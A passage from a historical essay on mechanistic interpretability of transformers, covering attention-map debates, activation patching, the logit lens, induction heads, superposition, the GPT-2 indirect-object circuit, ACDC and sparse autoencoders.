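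The last result is good evidence that the original weights had picked out informative words. But the third test supports part of Jain and Wallace's case, and Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that it should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. They distinguished a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and came to a similar view, finding that attention predicts importance, but only noisily.

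Researchers still require other evidence before treating an attention map as the cause of an output. They also improved the maps. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several of these changes, including one that accounts for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply, since a large weight on a very small vector adds almost nothing. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a later review that found that whether attention explains an output depends heavily on the task.

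The two main papers drew their conclusions from recurrent networks, so they apply to transformers only by analogy. Clark and colleagues also had a different aim from the people Jain and Wallace were criticising. They wanted to know what BERT had learned about language and did not claim to explain individual predictions. That is a fair defence, but their result still shows only what information can be read from BERT's attention maps.

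### Causal mediation

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied a method from statistics to transformers. Mediation analysis separates a cause's direct effect from the effect it has through intermediate variables, called mediators. For example, if a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin for them, some of the drug's effect on their health comes through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated individual neurons and attention heads as mediators between a model's input and its output.

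They studied gender bias, mainly in GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", one version of the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

To find out how much of this passes through one component $z$, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set $z$ to the value it has when the sentence contains "man". If $y$ is the ratio of "he" to "she", the indirect effect is

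$$\text{IE}(z)=\frac{y(\text{nurse},\,z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})}-1.$$

For example, if changing a neuron in this way doubled the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect would be 1. This method later became known as activation patching. Unlike pruning, it involves no retraining, so the network cannot adapt to the change.

To test attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They then patched in the attention weights that each head has when "he" replaces "she". In the small version of GPT-2, patching 10 heads was enough to match the effect of patching all 144, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. A version with random weights showed no such concentration. Vig had already linked one of the three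 most influential heads to pronouns in 2019 by looking at its attention map, so in this case the causal test supported the interpretation of the map.

The method shows which components an effect passes through, but not how they produce it. Vig and colleagues found that one influential head attends to the stereotypical person, another to the words after that person is mentioned, and a third to the other person. They did not trace what information these heads copy or how later layers turn it into a prediction.

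### The logit lens

In August 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which uses the residual stream to show what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers.

A transformer makes its prediction in a few steps. After the last layer, it rescales the residual stream at the current position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The residual stream has the same width after every layer, so the same steps also work on the stream $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

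$$p_\ell=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The most probable token in $p_\ell$ is the provisional prediction at layer $\ell$. Repeating this for every layer shows how the prediction develops.

Suppose a tiny model has a residual stream of two numbers and two tokens, "Paris" with the row (1, 0) and "the" with the row (0, 1). If we leave out the rescaling for simplicity, a stream of (0.5, 1.5) after an early layer gives scores of 0.5 for "Paris" and 1.5 for "the", so "Paris" has a probability of about 27%. If a later layer adds (2.5, 0), the stream becomes (3, 1.5) and the probability of "Paris" rises to about 82%. A researcher would conclude that something in the later layer supplied the answer.

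On GPT-2, the provisional predictions usually became sensible guesses well before the last layer and then moved towards the final output. The lens needs no training, so it can't memorise labels as a probe can. It would be hard to use on a CNN like InceptionV1, whose layers have different widths, so the transformer's design made interpretation easier in this respect.

The logit lens assumes that earlier layers represent tokens in the same directions as the last layer, which may not be true. An unreadable result could mean that the layer contains no prediction yet, or that it represents one differently. The later "tuned lens" learns a separate correction for each layer. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that critics have also faulted the logit lens for giving a largely incomplete causal explanation. It shows that a prediction has appeared in the residual stream, but researchers have to intervene on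 the model to find out which components produced it.

### How long these tools took

| Result | Date | Time since the transformer (June 2017) | Time since BERT (October 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles and removal of heads in translation models | May 2019 | 1 year 11 months | 7 months |
| Heads that follow grammar in BERT | June 2019 | 2 years | 8 months |
| Structural probe on BERT | June 2019 | 2 years | 8 months |
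| Causal mediation in GPT-2 | April 2020 | 2 years 10 months | 1 year 6 months |
| Logit lens on GPT-2 | August 2020 | 3 years 2 months | 1 year 10 months |

Read-outs therefore took at most two years to catch up, and arguably less, since Raganato and Tiedemann compared a translation transformer's attention heads with parse trees in 2018, though only with overall scores. Causal tests took just under two years if pruning counts, or nearly three if the rest of the network must stay unchanged.

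BERT may be the fairer starting point for a comparison with CNNs, since the CNN intervals also start from a successful network, AlexNet, rather than the architecture itself. Counting from BERT, read-outs took eight months for transformers, compared with eleven for CNNs. Even counting from 2017, work on interpreting transformers was not behind, since three years after AlexNet researchers had neither automatic labels for neurons nor reliable feature visualisation for CNNs.

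Researchers in this period knew that certain attention heads connect verbs to their objects and that some heads matter more than others, but nobody traced a circuit in a transformer from input to output. They also knew little about how MLP layers work, although these contain about two-thirds of the weights in each encoder layer of the original transformer.

The measured lag therefore depends heavily on where a history starts. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often begin their review of language models in 2021 or 2022, partly because that community grew up separately from the one that studied BERT. Counting to Anthropic's first theoretical framework, in December 2021, gives a lag of four and a half years. That is reasonable for a theory of how transformer components work together, but it is more than twice as long as read-outs took. The later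 researchers knew of some of the earlier work. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), also from Anthropic, cites both the pruning study and the analysis of BERT's heads. These researchers continued to study individual heads and to use patching and the logit lens, and they began to ask how heads in different layers work together.

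## 2021–2022: the new theory that transformers required

In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues published a mathematical framework for using a transformer's weights to work out how attention heads in different layers combine to produce an output. They wanted to reverse-engineer language models as the Circuits thread had done with InceptionV1, but they had to rethink much of the older approach.

### What did not carry over from CNNs

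The Circuits approach of naming neurons and then reading the weights between them runs into trouble outside a transformer's MLP layers.

One difficulty is that CNNs have nothing like an attention head. A convolutional neuron multiplies each input by a fixed weight, whereas an attention head computes its weights between positions by multiplying one part of the input by another, so they change with the input.

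The other difficulty is that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning the architecture doesn't make any of the stream's axes special. In a CNN, each neuron's activation passes separately through a non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. This encourages features to line up with individual neurons, which probably explains why random rotations destroyed most of the concept detectors in the Network Dissection experiments. By contrast, the layers of a transformer only multiply the residual stream by matrices and add to it.

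Suppose one layer writes a feature along the direction (1, 0) and a later layer reads it with the weights (1, 0). The dot product is 1. If we rotate both by 45 degrees, the first layer writes along (0.71, 0.71), the later one reads with (0.71, 0.71), and the product is still 1. We could apply the same rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream without changing anything the model does, so there is no reason to expect a single number in the stream, such as the 212th, to mean anything by itself.

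The same linearity also makes connections between layers easier to study. If an early layer writes to the stream with the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and a later one reads from it with $W_{\text{in}}$, the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ gives the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights, and preferred analyzing them to analyzing the stream itself, which is crowded. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have already written to the stream for each of its dimensions.

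### Where a head looks and what it copies

Programmers usually describe an attention layer as stacking the results $r^1, r^2, \dots$ of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, because this runs faster. Elhage and colleagues cut the matrix into one block per head:

$$W_O\begin{bmatrix} r^1\\ r^2\\ \vdots\end{bmatrix}=W_O^1r^1+W_O^2r^2+\dots$$

The two sides are equal, but the right-hand side shows that each head adds its own term to the residual stream independently of the other heads in its layer. Researchers can therefore study the heads one at a time.

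A single head also separates into two parts. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_OW_V)\,x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\underset{j}{\text{softmax}}\big(x_i^{\top}(W_Q^{\top}W_K)\,x_j\big),$$

leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$. The four matrices of the head appear only as two products. The query-key circuit, $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, determines where the head looks. The output-value circuit, $W_OW_V$, determines what it copies from there and how this affects the position that receives it. Researchers don't have to interpret a query, key or value vector by itself, which is fortunate because these have no privileged axes either.

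The attention maps that researchers had studied in BERT show only the output of the query-key circuit. A map can show that a head connects "soup" to "ate", but not what information about "ate" the head passes on.

### Path expansion

To connect these circuits to the words a model reads and predicts, Elhage and colleagues removed the MLP layers and biases and ignored layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer. The simplest case has no layers. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns the current token into a vector, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns that vector directly into scores for the next token. Their product $W_UW_E$ is a table with a score for every pair of tokens. At best, it can record which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

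Adding one attention layer gives

$$\text{logits}_i=W_UW_E\,t_i+\sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_UW_O^hW_V^hW_E\big)\,t_j,$$

where $t_j$ is a list of zeros with a 1 in the place of the token at position $j$. This is the ordinary rule for multiplying out brackets, $a(1+b)c=ac+abc$, applied to layers. The first term is the direct path from the current token to the prediction, and every other term is a path through one head. The attention scores expand in the same way, to $t_i^{\top}(W_E^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_KW_E)\,t_j$.

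Two tables therefore describe each head. One shows how strongly each token attends to each earlier token, and the other shows which next tokens become more likely as a result. In "keep in mind", for instance, a head at "in" can attend to "keep" and raise the score of "mind".

The tables also explain why a head that helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" mistakenly makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely too. Its first table pairs "keep" with both "in" and "at", and its second pairs "keep" with both "mind" and "bay", but nothing links "in" to "mind" or "at" to "bay". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the weights, which is good evidence that the expansion describes what these models compute.

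The models are still not simple, because each table has 2.5 billion entries when the vocabulary is about 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding to knowing how to query a large database. So they looked for ways to summarize the tables, and found that in one model 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token made that same token more likely to come next.

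The number of paths also grows quickly with depth. At each layer, a path can either stay in the residual stream or go through one of the heads, so a model with two layers of 12 heads has 13 × 13 = 169 paths, and one with twelve such layers has about 23 trillion. In the two-layer model, removing the combined effect of all 144 paths that go through two heads made little difference to the predictions. But this test kept the attention patterns fixed, and the heads interacted mainly by changing other heads' patterns.

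### An induction head, step by step

Induction heads are the main example. They continue a sequence that has appeared before. If the text so far ends with "blue lamp and blue", an induction head makes "lamp" more likely to come next. It depends on a head in an earlier layer.

1. **The earlier head records the previous token.** At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies that token into a separate part of the residual stream. The stream at "lamp" now also contains the information that "blue" came before it.
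2. **The induction head finds the match.** At the second "blue", its query looks for positions whose previous token was "blue". Its keys read the information that the earlier head added, so the match is at "lamp".
3. **The induction head copies.** Its output-value circuit takes the token "lamp" from that position and raises its score as the next word.

| Position | Token | Recorded previous token | Match with "blue"? |
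|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none | no |
| 2 | lamp | blue | yes |
| 3 | and | lamp | no |
| 4 | blue | and | no |

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output changes another head's keys. In the equations, it adds a term to the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$:

$$t_i^{\top}\big(W_E^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,W_OW_V^{\text{prev}}\,W_E\big)\,t_{j-1}$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the induction head, and $W_OW_V^{\text{prev}}$ is the output-value circuit of the earlier head. If the matrix in brackets gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens, the induction head attends to position $j$ whenever the token at position $j-1$ matches the current token. A one-layer model can't do this because each key depends only on the token at its own position.

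An attention map of the induction head would correctly show "blue" attending to "lamp", but not why. The first head's map, viewed separately, would show only attention to the previous word. Earlier studies examined heads one at a time, so they could not have explained this behaviour.

To test the explanation, Elhage and colleagues gave the model random tokens repeated three times, so that knowledge of language couldn't help. The heads still attended to the token that would come next. The model's weights also fit the explanation. A matrix that maps tokens mostly to themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Every induction head in the model scored near the maximum on this measure for both matching and copying, although the measure doesn't strictly prove either.

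The published account was slightly too simple. Olah later reported that a software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads, and that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. Small differences in architecture also matter. GPT-2 stores positions in its residual stream, and there is evidence that some of its induction heads instead look up the position of the earlier "blue" and move one place forward.

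Researchers first traced a circuit in a toy transformer in December 2021, a little over three years after BERT. The first circuits in CNNs took longer to find, but they were in a full-sized image classifier.

### Induction heads in larger models

Three months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* presented evidence from 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

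In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, on average. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models showed no such rise and formed no induction heads.

To go beyond this correlation, the researchers changed the architecture. They let each key mix in the key from the position before, which gives a single layer the information that normally has to come from an earlier head:

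$$k_j'=\alpha\,k_j+(1-\alpha)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With this change, even one-layer models showed the abrupt improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. The researchers also removed individual heads from small trained models. In the models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

They had no such removal experiments for the large models. They had also saved only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so two changes could appear simultaneous without being closely linked. A more general change might also happen at that point, such as the model first learning to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small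 attention-only models, but medium and only correlational for large ones.

A few examples suggest that the heads do more than literal copying in large models. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, one head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the matching next word in another language. Another head was tested on invented lists in which, for example, a month followed by an animal was labelled 0 and a colour followed by a fruit was labelled 3. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also copied random sequences, so they meet the definition of an induction head. The researchers could not explain how the heads matched text by meaning, because that would have required understanding the MLP layers.

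### The MLP impasse

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues estimated that without understanding these layers, they could explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads exchange information with MLP layers.

Path expansion fails here because it depends on linearity. If a neuron receives 3 from one path and −2 from another, its total input is 1, and a function that sets negative numbers to zero returns 1. Applied to each path separately, the same function returns 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Each path's effect depends on the others, so the layer can't be expanded into independent terms.

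The alternative was to interpret individual neurons, as in the earlier work on CNNs. The researchers had little success with this, although it had looked promising because MLP neurons have a privileged basis and outnumber the residual dimensions. They understood the MLP layers less well than the rest of the transformer, even though these layers most resembled a CNN. They could make sense of some neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings, but rarely of neurons elsewhere.

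In June 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, called this failure "a major blocker to further progress". They tried to avoid the problem by changing the architecture. Their new activation function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a softmax over the layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{softmax}(x)$$

A signal concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a signal spread over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This makes the network more likely to represent each feature with its own neuron. In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models.

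SoLU alone reduced a model's performance as much as making it 30–50% smaller. An extra normalisation step restored the performance, but it may also have let the model spread some features over many neurons again. SoLU makes the activations of such a feature small, and the normalisation enlarges them. Later layers can then use the feature, but a researcher examining the activations before normalisation would probably overlook it. Elhage and colleagues took these results as moderate evidence for superposition, since forcing each feature into one neuron should reduce performance if the network has more features than neurons.

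### Superposition in a toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this idea in September on networks so small that they knew all the features in advance. The network compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to recover the original:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error $\sum_i I_i(x_i-x_i')^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

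The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network could use the dimension for the first feature and ignore the second, or it could store them in opposite directions, with $W=(1,-1)$. The second arrangement, with $b=0$, gives these results:

| Features $x$ | Stored number $h$ | Recovered features $x'$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) |

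With $h=0.8$, for example, multiplying by $W^{\top}$ gives (0.8, −0.8), and ReLU sets the negative number to zero. One dimension can therefore store two features perfectly as long as only one is active at a time. When both are active, they partly cancel out, and the network recovers neither correctly.

The benefit of sharing a dimension depends on how sparse the features are. Let $p=1-S$ be the probability that a feature is active, and suppose both features are equally important. Ignoring the second feature causes an error whenever it is active, giving an average squared error of $p/3$. Sharing the dimension causes an error only when both are active, giving an average of $p^2/3$. If each feature is active 10% of the time, sharing reduces the average tenfold, from about 0.033 to 0.0033. If both are always active, the two averages are equal and sharing has no benefit.

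In a larger example, the researchers trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1 and all directions have length 1, its two neighbours each receive a false signal of cos 72°, or about 0.31. The other two receive about −0.81, which ReLU removes. A slightly negative $b$ reduces the remaining false signals. The network can represent three extra features this way, but with some interference.

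This explains why polysemantic neurons exist. Each neuron is one axis of the space, so if there are more features than axes, the features can't each have their own. It also fits the observation that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the edges that earlier layers detect. Language contains even rarer features. A model may have a feature for a person whose name appears less than once in a million tokens, and that feature hardly ever interferes with others.

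The toy models also showed that a network can do simple calculations on features in superposition, such as finding absolute values. This matters for MLP layers, which have to process features as well as store them. But the researchers chose the features, their sparsity and the training task themselves, and they wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. The pentagons in particular may occur only in toy models.

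"Toy Models of Superposition" described three ways forward. Developers could train models without superposition, though these would probably perform much worse. Researchers could leave the model unchanged and search its activations for more directions than it has neurons, which is what sparse autoencoders later did. Or they could combine the two approaches, using models whose superposition is easier to untangle. The paper expected the search in a large language model to involve data on millions of neurons over billions of tokens, so the theory led to an engineering problem.

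### Was theory the bottleneck?

The MLP impasse is the best argument that missing theory held the field back. Anthropic's researchers had large models and their own software for examining them, and some had worked on InceptionV1, but they still made little progress on most of a transformer's parameters. Two years later, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) reported that MLP layers still made detailed circuit analysis difficult, because an interpretable feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own non-linear step.

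The argument is much weaker for attention. Elhage and colleagues wrote that most of their mathematical observations weren't new. Dong and colleagues had already derived the same expansion into paths while studying what transformers can express, and the logit lens had relied on the linear residual stream since August 2020. Elhage and colleagues' new contribution was using this mathematics to explain what a trained model does. The framework took about a year of discussion and experiments, so hardly anyone was probably attempting it for much of the four and a half years since 2017.

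Convolution is also less foreign to attention than it first appears. A convolution over a sequence takes the vector at each offset $v$, multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_v$ and adds up the results:

$$y_i=\sum_v W_v\,x_{i+v}=\sum_v\sum_j A^v_{ij}\,W_v\,x_j,\qquad A^v_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } j=i+v\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The right-hand side has the same form as a sum of attention heads. Each offset acts like a head that always attends the same number of positions away, and $W_v$ takes the place of the output-value circuit. (A real head can copy only a limited number of dimensions, so matching one offset exactly might take several heads.) A CNN lacks the query-key circuit, which makes $A$ depend on the input. The theory that transformers specifically required was therefore fairly narrow, covering how a head determines where to attend and how earlier heads can change that.

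Superposition, by contrast, was a problem for all these networks, and *Zoom In* had already proposed it as the cause of polysemantic neurons in a CNN. *Toy Models of Superposition* traces the idea back further, to research on words with several meanings, and notes its close relation to compressed sensing, an established field of mathematics. The toy model contains no attention and is small enough to run in an online notebook, so it required neither transformers nor large computers. The paper appeared nine years and nine months after AlexNet and five years and three months after the transformer. This delay should not be counted towards the transformer's lag, because the theory had also been missing for CNNs.

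The move to transformers probably made the gap matter more, though. In InceptionV1, researchers could trace many circuits through neurons with a single clear meaning and leave the polysemantic ones for later. In language models, too few neurons had a single clear meaning for this approach to work. The toy model suggests that this is partly because features occur rarely in text. If so, language models with other architectures would have had the same problem.

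More recent work casts some doubt on how much the MLP impasse was a matter of theory. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits through the ordinary MLP neurons of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost completely on a test of subject-verb agreement. These circuits were as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

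Two changes produced this result. Earlier comparisons had used the layer's output after its projection back into the residual stream, where the axes have no special meaning. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues then replaced the usual method of estimating each neuron's influence with a more accurate one that needs only a single backward pass through the model. It uses a rule from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Voita and colleagues had adapted for attention heads in 2019.

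The first change would not have helped the Anthropic team in 2021, since they were already looking at the neurons' own activations, but the second might have. The team wanted to give each neuron a meaning that holds for all text, whereas Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that matter in one task. A neuron can be essential to verb agreement while also responding to several unrelated things. The result doesn't refute superposition, but it suggests that better measurements could have produced useful circuits through MLP layers before anyone knew how to separate the features.

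## 2022–2026: from hand-traced circuits to tools for production models

By mid-2022, researchers could explain how two attention heads work together in a toy transformer, but not how a full-sized language model does any particular task. They lacked a traced circuit in such a model, a feature dictionary for a production model, and software for tracing how a model produces a single answer. All three appeared between November 2022 and March 2025, though each covered less than its name suggests.

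### A circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the smallest version of GPT-2 finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the model's performance by subtracting the wrong name's score (logit) from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences.

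Wang and colleagues looked for the responsible attention heads with activation patching, which Vig and colleagues had applied to gender bias in 2020. Wang's team replaced one head's output with its value from a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. A large fall means the head carries information about the names. But a head can affect the model's output directly or by changing what later heads do, and ordinary patching doesn't separate the two effects. The team therefore developed path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen paths, such as those that reach the model's output without passing through another head. They found the heads that write the answer, then the earlier heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input.

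The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups:

| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Previous token heads | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", find that record and also pass on the position of the first "John" |
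| S-inhibition heads | At "to", collect this information and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | At "to", attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

The model therefore finds the repeated name, rules it out and outputs the other one. The induction heads were a surprise because in the toy transformer they predicted the next word of a repeated sequence, whereas here other heads use their output as a pointer to a position.

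Wang and colleagues tested each role separately. On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed names directly through each head's output-value circuit. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

To test the whole circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with unrelated names. The average keeps the information that a name belongs at that point in the sentence, but not which name. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They called this property faithfulness.

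A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. When the researchers removed all name movers from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, although it left out heads the model can use.

The researchers therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked that the two still behaved alike. They did when the researchers removed randomly chosen heads or whole groups. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, the gap between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original effect. The model must have other ways to do the task that the circuit leaves out.

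If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating both should confuse it, and this prediction proved correct. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

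They also left the MLP layers intact. The model usually still worked when they removed any one of these layers except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together. Their account therefore explains how heads move information about names while most of the model's parameters remain active.

This is a traced circuit by the definition used here, though the model was small and already old. It appeared five years and five months after the transformer, or four years and one month after BERT. The equivalent for CNNs appeared seven years and three months after AlexNet. The comparison is loose because the CNN circuits connected individual features, while this one connects whole attention heads, but it doesn't suggest that interpretability took longer to reach this stage for transformers.

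### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed that several teams were following the same procedure. The teams chose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decided how finely to divide the model, and then patched one connection after another. The paper introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching.

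ACDC treats the model as a graph $G$ whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the information that passes along it with the value from a corrupted input, such as a sentence with different names. If $H$ is the current graph and $H'$ is the same graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge permanently when

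$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H')-D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau.$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far the reduced graph's predictions are from the full model's, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 continues with a number above 17. An earlier team had traced the circuit behind this behavior by hand. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which the earlier team had also found, and recovered all five types of component in their circuit.

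But ACDC's results depended a lot on its settings. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, it did badly when it patched in corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros. On another task, the order in which it tested the edges changed the result. Researchers studying an unfamiliar circuit have no correct answer to compare against, so they can't tell which settings to trust.

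ACDC also finds only the connections between components. A researcher still has to choose the task, construct the corrupted inputs and work out what each component does. Since one head can do different things in different sentences, even a perfect graph of heads doesn't describe what any head represents in general.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The work on superposition had suggested a finer unit than the head or neuron: directions in the activations. Anthropic's researchers first continued with the alternative they had begun with SoLU, training models to have no superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains that they gave this up because even a model that activates only one neuron at a time may give that neuron several meanings, since this improves its predictions.

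Their example is a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

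They therefore left the model as it was and trained a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on its activations. The SAE has one unit for each feature it might find. For an activation vector $x$, it calculates how strongly each feature $i$ is present,

$$f_i(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(w_i\cdot(x-b_d)+b_i\big),$$

and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the features' directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{x}=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

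Training adjusts the weights $w_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $b_d$ to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x),$$

where each $d_i$ has length 1. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation of the features, which encourages the SAE to use only a few of them at a time.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the SAE has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the vector from the first two, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. Both are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. If vectors in this third direction occur often, learning it lowers the SAE's training loss, even though no single neuron represents it.

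The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strong a feature is. If the third feature has strength $f$, the loss is $(5-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is lowest at $f=5-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=1$, the SAE's estimate is 4.5 instead of 5. Later designs avoid this by deciding which features are active separately from estimating their strength, or by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features.

Little of this mathematics was new. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to research on sparse coding from the 1990s. Bricken and colleagues preferred an SAE to more powerful methods of the same family, partly because the stronger methods might find features that the language model itself cannot access. The theory in *Toy Models of Superposition* gave researchers a reason to try an old technique, and they had it working on a small transformer about a year later.

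### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published their results on a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, the simplest kind of language model they felt they didn't understand. One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained SAEs of different sizes on 8 billion activation vectors and mostly studied one with 4,096 features.

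Many of these features had a clear meaning, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Some were unexpected. An SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, and one of these responded mainly to base64 that encodes ordinary text, which researchers probably wouldn't have thought to train a probe for.

To measure how much the features explain, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This hurt the model's predictions 21% as much as removing the layer would, so the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. A version with 131,072 features and a different penalty recovered 94.5%. The researchers warned against reading too much into these percentages, since explaining the last few points may take a very large number of rare features.

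Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently applied SAEs to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues cite an early version of their paper. The two groups arrived at the method at about the same time, which suggests that the superposition theory had made it a fairly obvious next step.

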